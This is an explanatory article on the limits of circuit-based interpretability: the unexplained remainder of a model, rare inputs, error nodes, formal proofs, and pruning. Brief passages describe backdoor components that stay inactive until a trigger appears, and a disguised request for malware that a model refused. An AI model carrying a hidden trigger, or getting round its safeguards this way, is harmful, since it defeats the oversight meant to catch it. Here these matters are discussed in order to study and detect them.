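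Repeating the search shows how much a circuit depends on chance, and Méloux and colleagues recommend publishing the average overlap between runs. Keeping only the edges that recur can remove some of the noise, but requiring them to recur in every run can remove useful edges too. If two edges are interchangeable and each search picks one at random, this requirement will probably discard both. That is probably why, in the largest Pythia model, the edges common to all five conditions did much worse than those found in at least three.

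## What can be hidden in components that seem not to matter?

Researchers leave most of the model outside any circuit they identify, usually because ablating those parts barely changed the score. But that score is an average over the inputs they tested, so the same parts may still determine the model's answer on other inputs, or on a few tested inputs that were too few to affect the average.

### Rare inputs

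Suppose ablating the remainder shifts the logit difference by 5 on one input in 1,000 and by 0 on all others. The average shift is only 0.005, yet a shift of 5 is enough to flip a typical IOI decision in GPT-2 small, where the average logit difference is 3.56. A test on 300 random inputs has about a 74% chance ($0.999^{300}$) of missing every affected input.

When a test finds no flips, we can work out how common they might still be. If the true flip rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no flips in $n$ independent inputs is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate that makes this probability 5%:

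$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

To show that flips occur on fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs, researchers need about 3,000 inputs with no flips. For 1 in a million, they need about 3 million. One flip among $n$ inputs raises the upper limit on the flip rate from about $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$.

Testing 3,000 IOI sentences from 15 templates can bound the flip rate only for sentences from those templates. To bound it for the text that users type, researchers have to sample that text. Even small changes of wording may matter, so *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) takes the circuit found on one variant of a task and measures how much less faithful it is on each of the others.

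A similar calculation works for the size of a circuit's errors. The largest error in a random sample of 59 inputs has a 95% chance of being at least as large as the 95th percentile of all errors. This matches the $3/n$ rule, since 3/59 is about 5%. But the largest error in the sample can be far above that percentile. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calculates that with 1,282 inputs, researchers can use the sample's 96th percentile instead of its maximum, which gives a tighter bound with the same confidence.

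### The worst cases of three circuits

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used this approach on the published circuits for IOI, Greater-Than and docstrings. They resample-ablated everything outside each circuit and measured the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's. In one version, the donor matched the original prompt except in the details that matter for the task, such as the names. In the other, any prompt from the task could be the donor. Each row below summarises a million pairs of prompt and donor per version.

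| Circuit | Mean, matched donor | Worst, matched donor | Mean, any donor | Worst, any donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Greater-Than | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |

With matched donors, the worst IOI case was 15 standard deviations above the mean. The prompts look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The full model's answer was "Stephen", but the circuit's was "Jacob", by a wide margin. In all ten worst matched cases the paper lists, the circuit repeated the giver's name, which is the mistake the IOI mechanism is supposed to prevent.

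Seven of those ten prompts involved a kiss or a necklace, although the dataset has eight possible objects. The researchers hypothesize that some parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active when a romantic object appears, though they did not locate any such parts.

The donor also contributes to the worst cases. When any donor was allowed, seven of the ten worst docstring cases shared the same one, a function with a parameter called "file". The circuit often predicted "file", although the word was not in the original prompt. Some of the divergence therefore comes from the donor's false information. But the word could reach the output only through connections outside the circuit, so those connections can carry parameter names, even if the model doesn't normally rely on them.

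The Greater-Than circuit did much better. Even with unmatched donors, its top answer matched the full model's in all ten of the worst cases. Those cases are also easy to explain, because a prompt about a dispute that began in 1694 leaves only a few valid end years, while a donor ending in "01" leaves nearly all of them. The two outputs therefore differ about as much as they can.

### The model's own mistakes

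Some of the most important rare inputs are those the model gets wrong. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, checked whether circuits make the same mistakes as the full model. Under mean ablation, the published IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 and agreed with GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but it reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors.

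GPT-2 small made only 225 errors on this task in one set of 26,000 prompts. At that error rate, a circuit with these two figures would still agree with the model on about 98.8% of all prompts.

The researchers then searched for attention heads to restore and added 63 combinations of a head and a token position to the circuit. On the 26,000 prompts, which they had kept out of the search, the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on the prompts that the model got right fell by 0.41 percentage points. The circuit reproduced about 137 more of the model's errors and about 106 fewer of its right answers. Adding the components behind most of the model's errors therefore raised average agreement over all prompts by only about 0.1 percentage points, which would be easy to miss.

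Since IOI has only two candidate answers, a circuit could also reproduce more errors by favouring the repeated name a little more on every prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that their additions did better than both a constant shift of this kind and random additions of the same size. They also traced how restored heads produced particular mistakes. In one case, the heads changed what the name movers attend to, and the circuit's answer changed from "Sara" to "Courtney", as in the full model.

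On other tasks, part of the gap between right and wrong answers comes from close decisions, where the model favours its answer by a small margin. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, a circuit in Llama 3.1 8B preserved 80.0% of the model's right answers and 54.9% of its wrong ones. Among right answers with margins as small as those of the wrong ones, it preserved only 46.7%. That circuit was unreliable on close decisions whether the model was right or wrong. On IOI, the gap remained after the researchers matched right and wrong answers by margin.

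### Many small effects

Components can also matter together when none of them matters much alone. Suppose 1,000 nodes in the remainder each shift the logit difference by 0.01. If all the shifts have the same sign, they add up to 10. If the signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the typical total is

$$0.01 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 0.3.$$

A slight imbalance between opposing effects is enough to make their total substantial. If 550 nodes each push the output one way by 0.01 and 450 push it the other way by the same amount, the total effect is 1. A researcher who dropped every node with an effect below 0.05 would drop all 1,000 nodes in each of these cases.

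Ablating the whole remainder at once measures its total effect only on the tested inputs, and the signs of the nodes' effects may change from one input to the next. If the signs are random and independent on each input, the total will have a magnitude of at least 1 on roughly one input in 600, which brings back the problem of rare inputs. If a certain type of input gives all the effects the same sign, the total there could approach 10. These figures also depend on the effects being additive, but removing backup components together can do more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

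### Uneven harm from pruning

Engineers often prune a network, removing many apparently unimportant parts so that it needs fewer resources to run. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) studied which inputs pruned networks handle worse. They trained 30 image classifiers at each level of pruning and compared them with 30 unpruned ones, using ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes of object.

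| Weights removed | Accuracy | Classes affected | Images affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

Removing half the weights lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point, but it affected 170 classes, meaning that their accuracy changed by significantly more or less than overall accuracy did. Among these classes, the average loss was much larger than the average gain. An image counts as affected if the pruned networks' most common answer for it differs from the unpruned networks' most common answer.

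The smallest counts may be mostly noise. At a 5% significance level, chance alone would make about 50 of 1,000 classes appear affected, which is not far below 68. Storing the weights at lower numerical precision changed accuracy by only 0.03 points but still affected 2,019 images, probably because close votes can differ between any two groups of 30 networks. The counts at 70% and 90% are too high for noise to explain.

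The affected images were also harder. Unpruned networks classified about 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all images. Human reviewers judged that 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other images, so some of them had no clear right answer. Another 44% required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others.

In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis on text. One of their tasks was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Removing half the weights of BERT, an older language model, changed the majority answer on 5% to 26% of the test items, depending on the pruning method. Accuracy fell much more on these items than on the whole test set, partly because the researchers had selected items whose answers changed. The affected texts also tended to be longer and more difficult,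 which is more informative because it means the harm was not random.

Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) avoided this selection problem in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* by comparing groups of speakers defined in advance. They removed layers from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, and retrained the part that connects it to a language model. Removing two of the largest version's 32 layers reduced the overall word error rate from 21.6% to 21.1%. But the rate for Black speakers rose from 27.2% to 28.1%, the only significant increase among the seven ethnic groups.

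This is modest evidence of hidden harm, because it comes from one training run and seven comparisons. With eight layers removed, the gap between Black and Asian speakers grew from 13.5 to 24.5 points, but the overall error rate was 37.6%, so the average also showed serious damage. In two smaller versions of Whisper, removing even the first two layers raised the overall error rate. Gaps between accents in a second dataset did not clearly widen.

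Average scores can also fail to show differences between two ways of pruning the same model. *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) modifies an existing pruning method to limit its effect on social bias, changing which weights it removes and how it adjusts the rest. Across nine language models, the change improved results on two bias benchmarks without affecting accuracy or the prediction of ordinary text.

Most of these studies retrained part of the network during or after pruning, which ablation experiments don't do, so some of the uneven harm may come from the retraining. But they do show that an average can change only slightly even when the results for particular inputs change a lot.

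### Components that stay inactive

Suppose a node outputs 0 on every test input and becomes active only when a certain phrase appears. Zero ablation replaces its 0 with 0, and so do mean and resample ablation if their replacement values come from the test inputs. The measured effect is exactly 0 whichever method and score researchers use, so to detect the node's effect they need an input that activates it.

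Components that seem not to matter can contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger. Research on backdoor defences has found that the components responsible for the harmful behaviour can stay inactive on inputs without the trigger, so some defences prune inactive components. A researcher who looked for a circuit using only inputs without the trigger would leave such components in the remainder.

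Forcing an inactive node to take a large value is an inconclusive test. Even the best circuits in the small XOR network failed it, and real inputs may never activate the node that strongly.

Inactive components also play a part in ordinary behaviour. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, that represent being unable to answer a question. Other features, which respond to familiar names, suppress them. The "can't answer" features are therefore inactive on a question about Michael Jordan, and ablating them should change nothing. If every test question were about a famous person, these features would look irrelevant, although they may stop the model from inventing facts about unfamiliar people.

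The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people and looking at features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. This method requires some idea of what to compare. Tens of millions of the model's features are inactive on any given prompt, and Ameisen and colleagues say they still need a way to identify the relevant ones without a hypothesis.

### The part that has no named nodes

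When the nodes of a circuit are learned features, there is also a remainder that belongs to no node at all. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation $x$ by a sum of features $\hat{x}$, and never does so perfectly:

$$x = \hat{x} + \varepsilon.$$

The reconstruction error $\varepsilon$ contains everything the features miss. Researchers often add it to the circuit as an "error node" so that the model's activations stay exactly the same. Nobody can interpret an error node, and the circuit doesn't explain where the node's value comes from.

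Error nodes can matter a lot. Marks and colleagues found that removing the residual stream errors from their subject-verb agreement circuits severely disrupted performance, while removing the errors in attention and MLP outputs did less damage. *RelP* (2025), which introduces another circuit-finding method, reports the same pattern. The features matter too, since Marks and colleagues eliminated the model's performance by ablating just a few of them while leaving every error node in place.

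Ameisen and colleagues measured the error in a related method. They trained a network of features, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the outputs of a model's MLPs. The normalised error was about 11.5% in an 18-layer model with 10 million features, and 21.7% in Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features.

The researchers also replaced the MLPs of the 18-layer model with the features and ran it without error nodes. Its most likely next token matched the original model's on only 50% of prompts. The prompts were fairly demanding, because they kept only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. But the result shows how moderate errors in each layer can build up over many layers.

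Putting the errors back to study a single prompt makes the output match the original by construction, so the match is not evidence that the features explain the answer. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) makes a similar point about circuits in general, since two very different functions can agree on one input.

Instead, the researchers draw an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature influences later features and the output. They then measure how much of that influence comes from error nodes. Nothing feeds into an error node, so every path traced back from the output ends either at one of these or at the words of the prompt. The replacement score is the share of influence that traces back to the prompt. The completeness score, which is unrelated to the earlier measures of that name, is more lenient. It measures how much of the direct input to each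 important node comes from something other than an error node.

One representative graph had a completeness score of 0.80. Its replacement score was 0.61, so 39% of the influence on the output traced back to error nodes. We would expect replacement to be lower because errors accumulate along a path. If errors supply 20% of the input at every step, only 64% of the influence along two-step paths is free of them.

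The graphs that people read leave out more. In a graph for completing an acronym, the completeness score was 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.70 at the default setting, which kept 55. Removed nodes count as errors in these scores.

Error nodes are also likely to dominate on unusual inputs, which may be the ones that safety researchers most want to understand. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software, disguising the request with misspellings and random capital letters. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what led to the refusal. They attribute the error nodes to how little the prompt resembles typical text.

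*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) shows the same dependence on familiar data. The paper's ordinary autoencoder was trained on single-token activations from a 7-billion-parameter model. Its error was 16.2% on new single-token activations and 35.5% on activations averaged over a whole turn of conversation, a kind of data it was not trained on.

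Larger autoencoders reduce the error, but perhaps not to zero. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined autoencoders of many sizes for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. Large autoencoders mostly had high error on the same pieces of text as small ones. A linear function of the original activation could predict roughly half of the error vector. This half probably includes features that the autoencoder has not yet learned, so adding features should shrink it.

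In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues examined, the size of the other half stayed roughly constant as the autoencoders grew, provided that the number of active features was fixed. When they trained new autoencoders on this half alone, the reconstructions were worse and the features less interpretable. Yet this half isn't harmless noise, because it increased the language model's loss in proportion to its size, just as the predictable half did.

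## Can the remainder be bounded by proof or removed?

However many inputs researchers test, the remainder may still change the model's answer on one they didn't try. Researchers can address this by proving a limit on what the remainder can do across a whole range of inputs, or by deleting the remainder and using only the circuit.

### From a bound to a decision

Suppose researchers prove that ablating the remainder shifts the logit difference by at most 1.5 on every input in some domain, and that the full model's margin there is always at least 2. The circuit then always gives the full model's answer, because at least 0.5 of the margin is left. In general, if the shift is at most $B$ and the margin is at least $m$, no decision can flip when

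$$B < m.$$

The argument covers rare inputs as long as they lie in the domain, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the remainder. (If there are more than two possible answers, it has to hold against each rival answer.)

If the best provable bound is 40, the true worst shift could still be 39 or 0.01. A search for damaging cases, like the one Bushnaq and colleagues ran on their decompositions, gives a lower bound, because the damage it finds really occurs. The true worst case therefore lies between the search result and the proved bound.

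The margin needs a proof too. Logits change continuously with the input, so any unbroken range of inputs that produces both "yes" and "no" answers also contains inputs with a margin of zero. Proofs therefore tend to cover small ranges around chosen inputs, or show how many inputs on a finite list are safe.

Provable bounds are often far too large because it is hard to track how components depend on each other. Suppose two nodes in the remainder contribute $4x$ and $-4x$ to the logit difference, where $x$ is between 0 and 1. They always cancel, but if we bound them separately, the first lies between 0 and 4 and the second between −4 and 0, so we can prove only that the total lies between −4 and 4. Splitting the range of $x$ into ten equal pieces and repeating the calculation on each narrows this to between −0.4 and 0.4. With 100 inputs instead of one, splitting each range into ten would give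 $10^{100}$ pieces. Modern verifiers track some of the dependencies and split the ranges more efficiently, but they still work poorly on large networks.

### Circuits checked by a verifier

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use such a verifier to find circuits. They join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. The verifier tries to prove that no input in a given range makes the two outputs differ by more than a tolerance $\delta$. The search goes through the components one by one and deletes each only if the proof still succeeds without it.

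The verifier can certify a circuit over a range of inputs, a range of replacement values, or both at once. The input range contains every image that differs from a chosen image by at most $\epsilon$ in each pixel, with the remainder set to zero. For replacement values, the circuit runs on the chosen images while the remainder takes any values it could have on some image in the input range. This second check rules out circuits that pass only because of one particular choice of replacement.

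The networks were small image models with 8 to 72 components. These components were single neurons in the digit classifier and convolutional filters in the other models. Each circuit had to work for a batch of about three images, usually of the same class. The table compares circuits checked only on those images with circuits that the verifier checked over the input range.

| Task | Size, sampled | Sampled circuits that hold over the range | Size, verified | Time to find a verified circuit |
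|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft position on a runway (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All of the verified circuits hold over the range because the search required it. The sampled circuits took less than a second to find, but most of them left out one to three components and failed within a tiny distance of the images used to find them.

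The main test compares only the logit of the right class, with a tolerance of 2 for digits, so a circuit can fail it and still answer correctly, or pass it and answer wrongly because another logit rose. Hadad and colleagues also tried a test closer to the margin argument, in which the right class must keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up. In this test, 73% of the sampled digit circuits held. The verified ones were more than twice as large, with 12.0 neurons instead of 5.2.

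Widening the range also makes circuits grow. When $\epsilon$ rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the average verified digit circuit grew from about 16 neurons to about 29, which is most of the network. In the object classifier, the circuits certified for a range of replacement values already averaged 65.6 of the 72 filters, so the guarantee covers the removal of only about six.

### Four levels of minimality

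Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four senses in which a circuit can be minimal. In a small example adapted from theirs, a network combines the outputs of six nodes by XOR. Node 1 outputs $x_2$, nodes 2 and 3 both output $x_1$, nodes 4 and 5 both output $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and node 6 always outputs 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network computes $x_2$.

| Level | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
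| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one node breaks the circuit | All six nodes |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one node breaks it | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of nodes breaks it | 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit is smaller | 1 |

The circuit made of nodes 1, 2 and 3 is only locally minimal, because one could remove nodes 2 and 3 together without breaking it. The last two circuits in the table share no nodes, yet both always give the right answer, so proving that a circuit works doesn't prove that it is the only one that does.

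A search that removes one node at a time can stop at a circuit from which no single node can be removed, even though a group of nodes could be. Hadad and colleagues prove that the search finds a subset-minimal circuit, where no group can be removed either, if adding nodes to a working circuit never breaks it. Ordinary ablation tests don't have this property, since node 1 works as a circuit by itself but gives the wrong answer when node 2 is added. A test that certifies the circuit over a range of inputs and a range of replacement values together does have it, provided that the replacement range is at least as wide as the input range and includes every mixture of the values it allows.

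They look for the smallest circuit using sets of nodes whose removal breaks the full model. Any working circuit must contain at least one node from each such set, so the size of the smallest collection of nodes that meets this condition is a lower limit on circuit size. In the digit network, they considered sets of up to three nodes, and some of the circuits they found matched the limit.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) certifies that a search will return the same circuit after a limited number of changes to the dataset. This addresses unstable searches but does not bound what the remainder can do.

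### Compact proofs

A proof can also start from an explanation of how the model works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 tiny transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. The head attends much more strongly to larger numbers and copies what it attends to.

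There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy. Understanding the model should make a shorter proof possible. For instance, Gross and colleagues prove that if a model of this type is right on certain simpler sequences, with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the original sequence, so they need to check only the simpler ones.

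| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Consider only two numbers at a time | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than 5 percentage points lower. Reducing computation a further 16-fold lowers the guaranteed accuracy much more. The drop from 70.2% to 34.9% comes from bounding two terms separately even though both depend on the same number, which is like bounding $4x$ and $-4x$ separately and missing that they cancel. Some of the other short proofs guaranteed almost no accuracy.

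Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a "pessimal ablation" because it has to allow for the most harmful values an unexplained part could take. One part of the attention calculation depends only on the order of the numbers. Setting it to zero changed average accuracy only from 99.92% to 99.93%, so an ordinary ablation study would discard it. The shorter proofs must instead assume the least favourable order.

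This pessimism is why unexplained noise loosens a bound so much. Many small effects in random directions mostly cancel, but without a reason why they can't line up, a proof has to allow for the case where they do. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they approximated each of the matrices behind the attention scores. The individual errors were small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, so the bound was trivial.

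They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors in a network don't build up. If so, better interpretability research won't always produce better proofs. They suggest estimating the typical case instead, but this would give up the guarantee for the rare inputs that motivated a proof.

### What a failed proof means

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) apply the margin argument to each input separately. Their networks have one hidden layer and learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. They build an idealised network that follows a proposed explanation exactly, then calculate a lower limit on its margin and an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can differ from its logits. The real network must be right on every input where the lower limit on the margin is larger than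 the upper limit on the difference, and the share of such inputs is the guaranteed accuracy.

Of 100 networks, 45 got a guarantee of at least 95%, in about a third of the time needed to run every input. About half got 0%. Many of the failures were informative, because inspection showed that those networks didn't fit the explanation. An earlier explanation of the same kind of network got 0% every time.

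Wu and colleagues still don't count a bound of 0% as strong evidence against an explanation, since the explanation may have been translated into a proof too pessimistically. Interventions on the network, by contrast, can appear to support a false explanation. When the researchers repeated the experiments once used to support the earlier explanation, they got similar results in a network where that explanation couldn't be true. A tight bound is therefore more convincing than a successful intervention.

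### How far proofs have scaled

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended this work to an MLP that adds numbers as on a clock face. Researchers could not explain the MLP until they recognised its calculation as a form of numerical integration. Each of these proofs required detailed study of one small type of network.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a way to automate the work. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder, except that one set of features has to reconstruct many layers at once. Anyone with a crosscoder for a model could use the same recipe to turn it into a proof. The recipe bounds the error $\varepsilon_l$ after each layer by

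$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \eta_l,$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify an existing error and $\eta_l$ is the new error it adds. If each of 12 layers can double an error and adds 0.01 of its own, the final bound is about 41, even if the real error stays tiny. In practice, the paper gets meaningful bounds within a single MLP layer of a 33-million-parameter story-writing model, but not for any full model.

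*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) bounds how far a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can be from the true activations when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. It does this one layer at a time in real language models, mainly GPT-2. The bounds were larger in later layers. Direct searches for bad cases also found larger errors there, so the increase was not only because the bounds were pessimistic. Retraining the autoencoder at layer 6 with the verifier's bound as part of the objective reduced the bound by about 90%.

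These results don't yet prove a limit on what GPT-2 can output. The verifier can't follow the synonyms through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff start again at each layer from a range built around sampled activations. To chain the layers, each range would have to contain everything the previous layer can produce, and at layer 6 the range was about five times too small. Even with a complete chain, an autoencoder might have no feature for some unsafe behaviour, which would then go unobserved.

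### Deploying only the circuit

If the remainder doesn't matter, researchers can delete it and deploy the circuit as a model of its own. They can then test the same model that people use, and no input can activate a deleted component. It also no longer matters whether the circuit works the same way as the full model.

However, the smaller model may be just as hard to understand, and it can behave differently on new inputs. For example, one of Drori's wrong-rule pronoun circuits would produce wrong pronouns whenever both names had the same gender. Deletion can also remove safeguards, such as the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, if the researchers' test questions never activate them.

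In small networks, proof can make deletion safer. *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification* (2021) removes neurons only when a verifier shows that the output won't change, or will change by no more than a small amount. Restricting the inputs to a smaller range lets it remove many more neurons. No such proof exists for language models, so researchers have to test the smaller model again.

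### Pruning a general model into a narrow one

Engineers have good reasons to try this anyway. A coding assistant doesn't need Roman history, and a model with fewer skills may have fewer dangerous ones. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (*On the creation of narrow AI*, 2025) also found that training a narrow model from scratch doesn't always work. None of 40 networks trained only on an artificial task built from simpler ones learned it, but 27 of 40 did when the training data included the simpler tasks.

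They then trained networks on two separate families of tasks and tried to prune away one family. Accuracy on the family they wanted to keep fell quickly, but 1,000 steps of further training restored it. The same amount of training on the unwanted family often restored some of the skill they had tried to remove. The two skills were entangled, meaning they depended on some of the same neurons, to a degree that varied between networks.

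Extra training before pruning helped. Michaud and colleagues trained on the wanted tasks with a penalty on the total size of each neuron's weights,

$$R(\theta) = \sum_g \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2},$$

where each group $g$ contains all the weights into and out of one neuron. The penalty pushes whole neurons towards zero, instead of weakening every neuron a little. Afterwards the researchers could prune more, and further training no longer brought back the unwanted skill.

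More realistic tasks gave less clear results. Pruning a digit classifier to fewer than 25 hidden neurons could still give 97% accuracy on even digits. Networks of that size didn't reach this consistently when trained from scratch or by distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one). The full network's accuracy on all digits was 98.7%. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing MLP neurons quickly made the model worse at predicting Python code, but training on more Python restored its performance.

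Surprisingly, after this recovery training, removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing those with the lowest estimated effect on Python. If Python depended on its own set of neurons, random pruning should have done more lasting damage. Michaud and colleagues conclude that the relevant features are spread widely, at least as far as they can judge from their estimates. They tested the pruned Llama models only on Python, so it isn't known which other skills survived.

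*Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (2026) found similar overlap in mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small MLPs ("experts") and use only a few for each token. At many levels of pruning, the remaining experts could translate without retraining. But the experts selected for different languages were largely the same, and they seem to support general abilities such as following instructions and formatting the output. Heavy pruning often disrupted these abilities more than translation.

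Some methods keep extra components on purpose. To make a Chinese medical model, *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models* (2025) removes only neurons that are relevant to neither Chinese nor medicine. The pruned model should therefore keep much of the original model's knowledge of other subjects in Chinese.

A more promising approach is to make skills separable from the start. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a mixture-of-experts model with 14 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer. They restricted all the tokens in a document to one shared pool of experts, so experts came to specialise in subjects such as mathematics or biology, whereas those in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model specialise more in surface patterns such as punctuation.

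| Experts kept | Accuracy lost, EMO | Accuracy lost, ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | About 1 point | About 10 points |
| 12.5% | About 3 points | About 15 points |

These are averages over subjects in a multiple-choice exam, with a different set of experts kept for each subject. The full model performed about as well as the ordinary model, scoring 42.8% on the exam compared with 42.4%, though it did slightly worse on several other benchmarks.

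This is good evidence that training can make a small part of a model sufficient for one subject, but weaker evidence that the part lacks other skills. A set of mathematics experts could score well on mathematics and still contain a lot of biology knowledge. Anyone who prunes a model to remove a dangerous skill has to test for that skill directly, and test again after some retraining, because retraining brought back the entangled skills in Michaud and colleagues' networks.

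## When is a low-impact remainder acceptable for deployment?

Organisations usually deploy the full model, because nobody can yet prove a useful limit on what a language model's remainder can do, and deleting the remainder may also delete skills and safeguards. They ablate nothing in deployment, so the model still gives its original answer on inputs where ablation flipped the decision in the laboratory. That answer may well be right. A flip means the explanation fails to predict the model on that input, not necessarily that the model is wrong.

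When a task has two possible answers and the circuit and the full model disagree, one of them must be right. Zhang and colleagues' figures for the published IOI circuit imply about 320 disagreements in 26,000 prompts, with the full model wrong in about 190 of them and right in the other 130. The full model was wrong on less than 1% of all prompts, so a disagreement was a good warning sign of an error. But both were wrong on about 34 other prompts, which a count of disagreements would miss. Measuring how often a model is wrong therefore requires testing the full model without ablation.

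Flips matter most when the explanation is the reason for trusting the model. Suppose a bank defends its loan model by showing that a circuit for comparing income with debts produces the decisions. Each flip is then an application where something else, perhaps the applicant's address, may have helped decide the outcome. If the bank relied only on the model's record of predicting who repays, the flips would hardly weaken its case.

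### What acceptance depends on

Whether a low-impact remainder is acceptable depends largely on the claim being made about the model. "The model files these invoices correctly" can be shown without identifying a circuit. "It files them by supplier" requires a circuit and a limit on how often the circuit and the model disagree. "It never uses anything except the supplier" is a claim about every possible invoice and the whole remainder.

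Ablation can support a claim such as "We are 95% confident that, on invoices like these 3,000, the circuit gives the model's answer at least 99.9% of the time when averages replace the remainder." Leaving out the kind of invoice or the type of replacement would make the claim broader than what has been tested. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers specify the model, the behaviour and the criteria for success in advance, and report failures and unexplained behaviour as well as successes.

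They also estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, which doesn't mean it accounts for 60–80% of decisions. Suppose the logit difference has a standard deviation of 2 across inputs, and a circuit explains 70% of its variance. The unexplained part then has a standard deviation of $2\sqrt{0.3}$, or about 1.1. If these errors follow a bell curve, they will almost never flip a decision with a margin of 5, but they will flip about a third of decisions with a margin of 0.5.

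Another of their measures, behavioural coverage, is the share of inputs on which ablating the circuit changes the score by at least some threshold. Coverage can be 100% even when the remainder also has a large effect on every input. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds like this may have no theoretical basis. For a deployment decision, the flip rate at each margin is more useful than either percentage.

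Whether a low-impact remainder is acceptable also depends on the range of inputs. A form with 12 yes-or-no boxes has only 4,096 possible inputs, so the operator can run the full model on all of them and check every answer. After that, the remainder can't produce a surprising answer, even if the explanation of the answers is wrong. The operator can't check every possible input when the model takes free text, and a flip rate applies only to text similar to the sample it was measured on.

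A use can be unacceptable even when the flip rate is low, if a missed case would do enough harm. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that many high-stakes financial and safety-critical applications don't use AI systems because nobody can fully set the limits on the systems' behaviour, and a small number of mistakes could do great harm.

Results also go out of date. Retraining a model can change the mechanism behind a behaviour even if the measured performance stays the same. Changing the system prompt doesn't alter the weights, but it does change the inputs. Someone has to repeat the flip test after either kind of change.

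Finally, other safeguards may catch what the explanation misses. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus*, a set of research priorities that came out of an international conference, organise AI safety research on the principle of defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection. A rough estimate of what gets through is

$$\text{harmful cases per day} = N \times u \times h \times (1 - c),$$

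where $N$ is the number of decisions per day, $u$ is the unexplained share, $h$ is the share of those that would cause harm, and $c$ is the share of harmful cases that other safeguards catch. With a million decisions, $u = 0.001$, $h = 0.1$ and $c = 0.9$, about 10 harmful cases get through each day.

The value of $c$ has to be estimated from the unexplained cases. A reviewer might catch 90% of ordinary mistakes but only 50% of strange ones, and 50 harmful cases would then get through each day. The formula also leaves out harmful decisions that the circuit does explain.

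An operator could use flips as a safeguard by running the circuit alongside the full model and sending every disagreement to a person. This would roughly double the computation and miss cases where both give the same wrong answer, but it wouldn't require anyone to understand the remainder. It would work best for tasks with a short list of possible answers.

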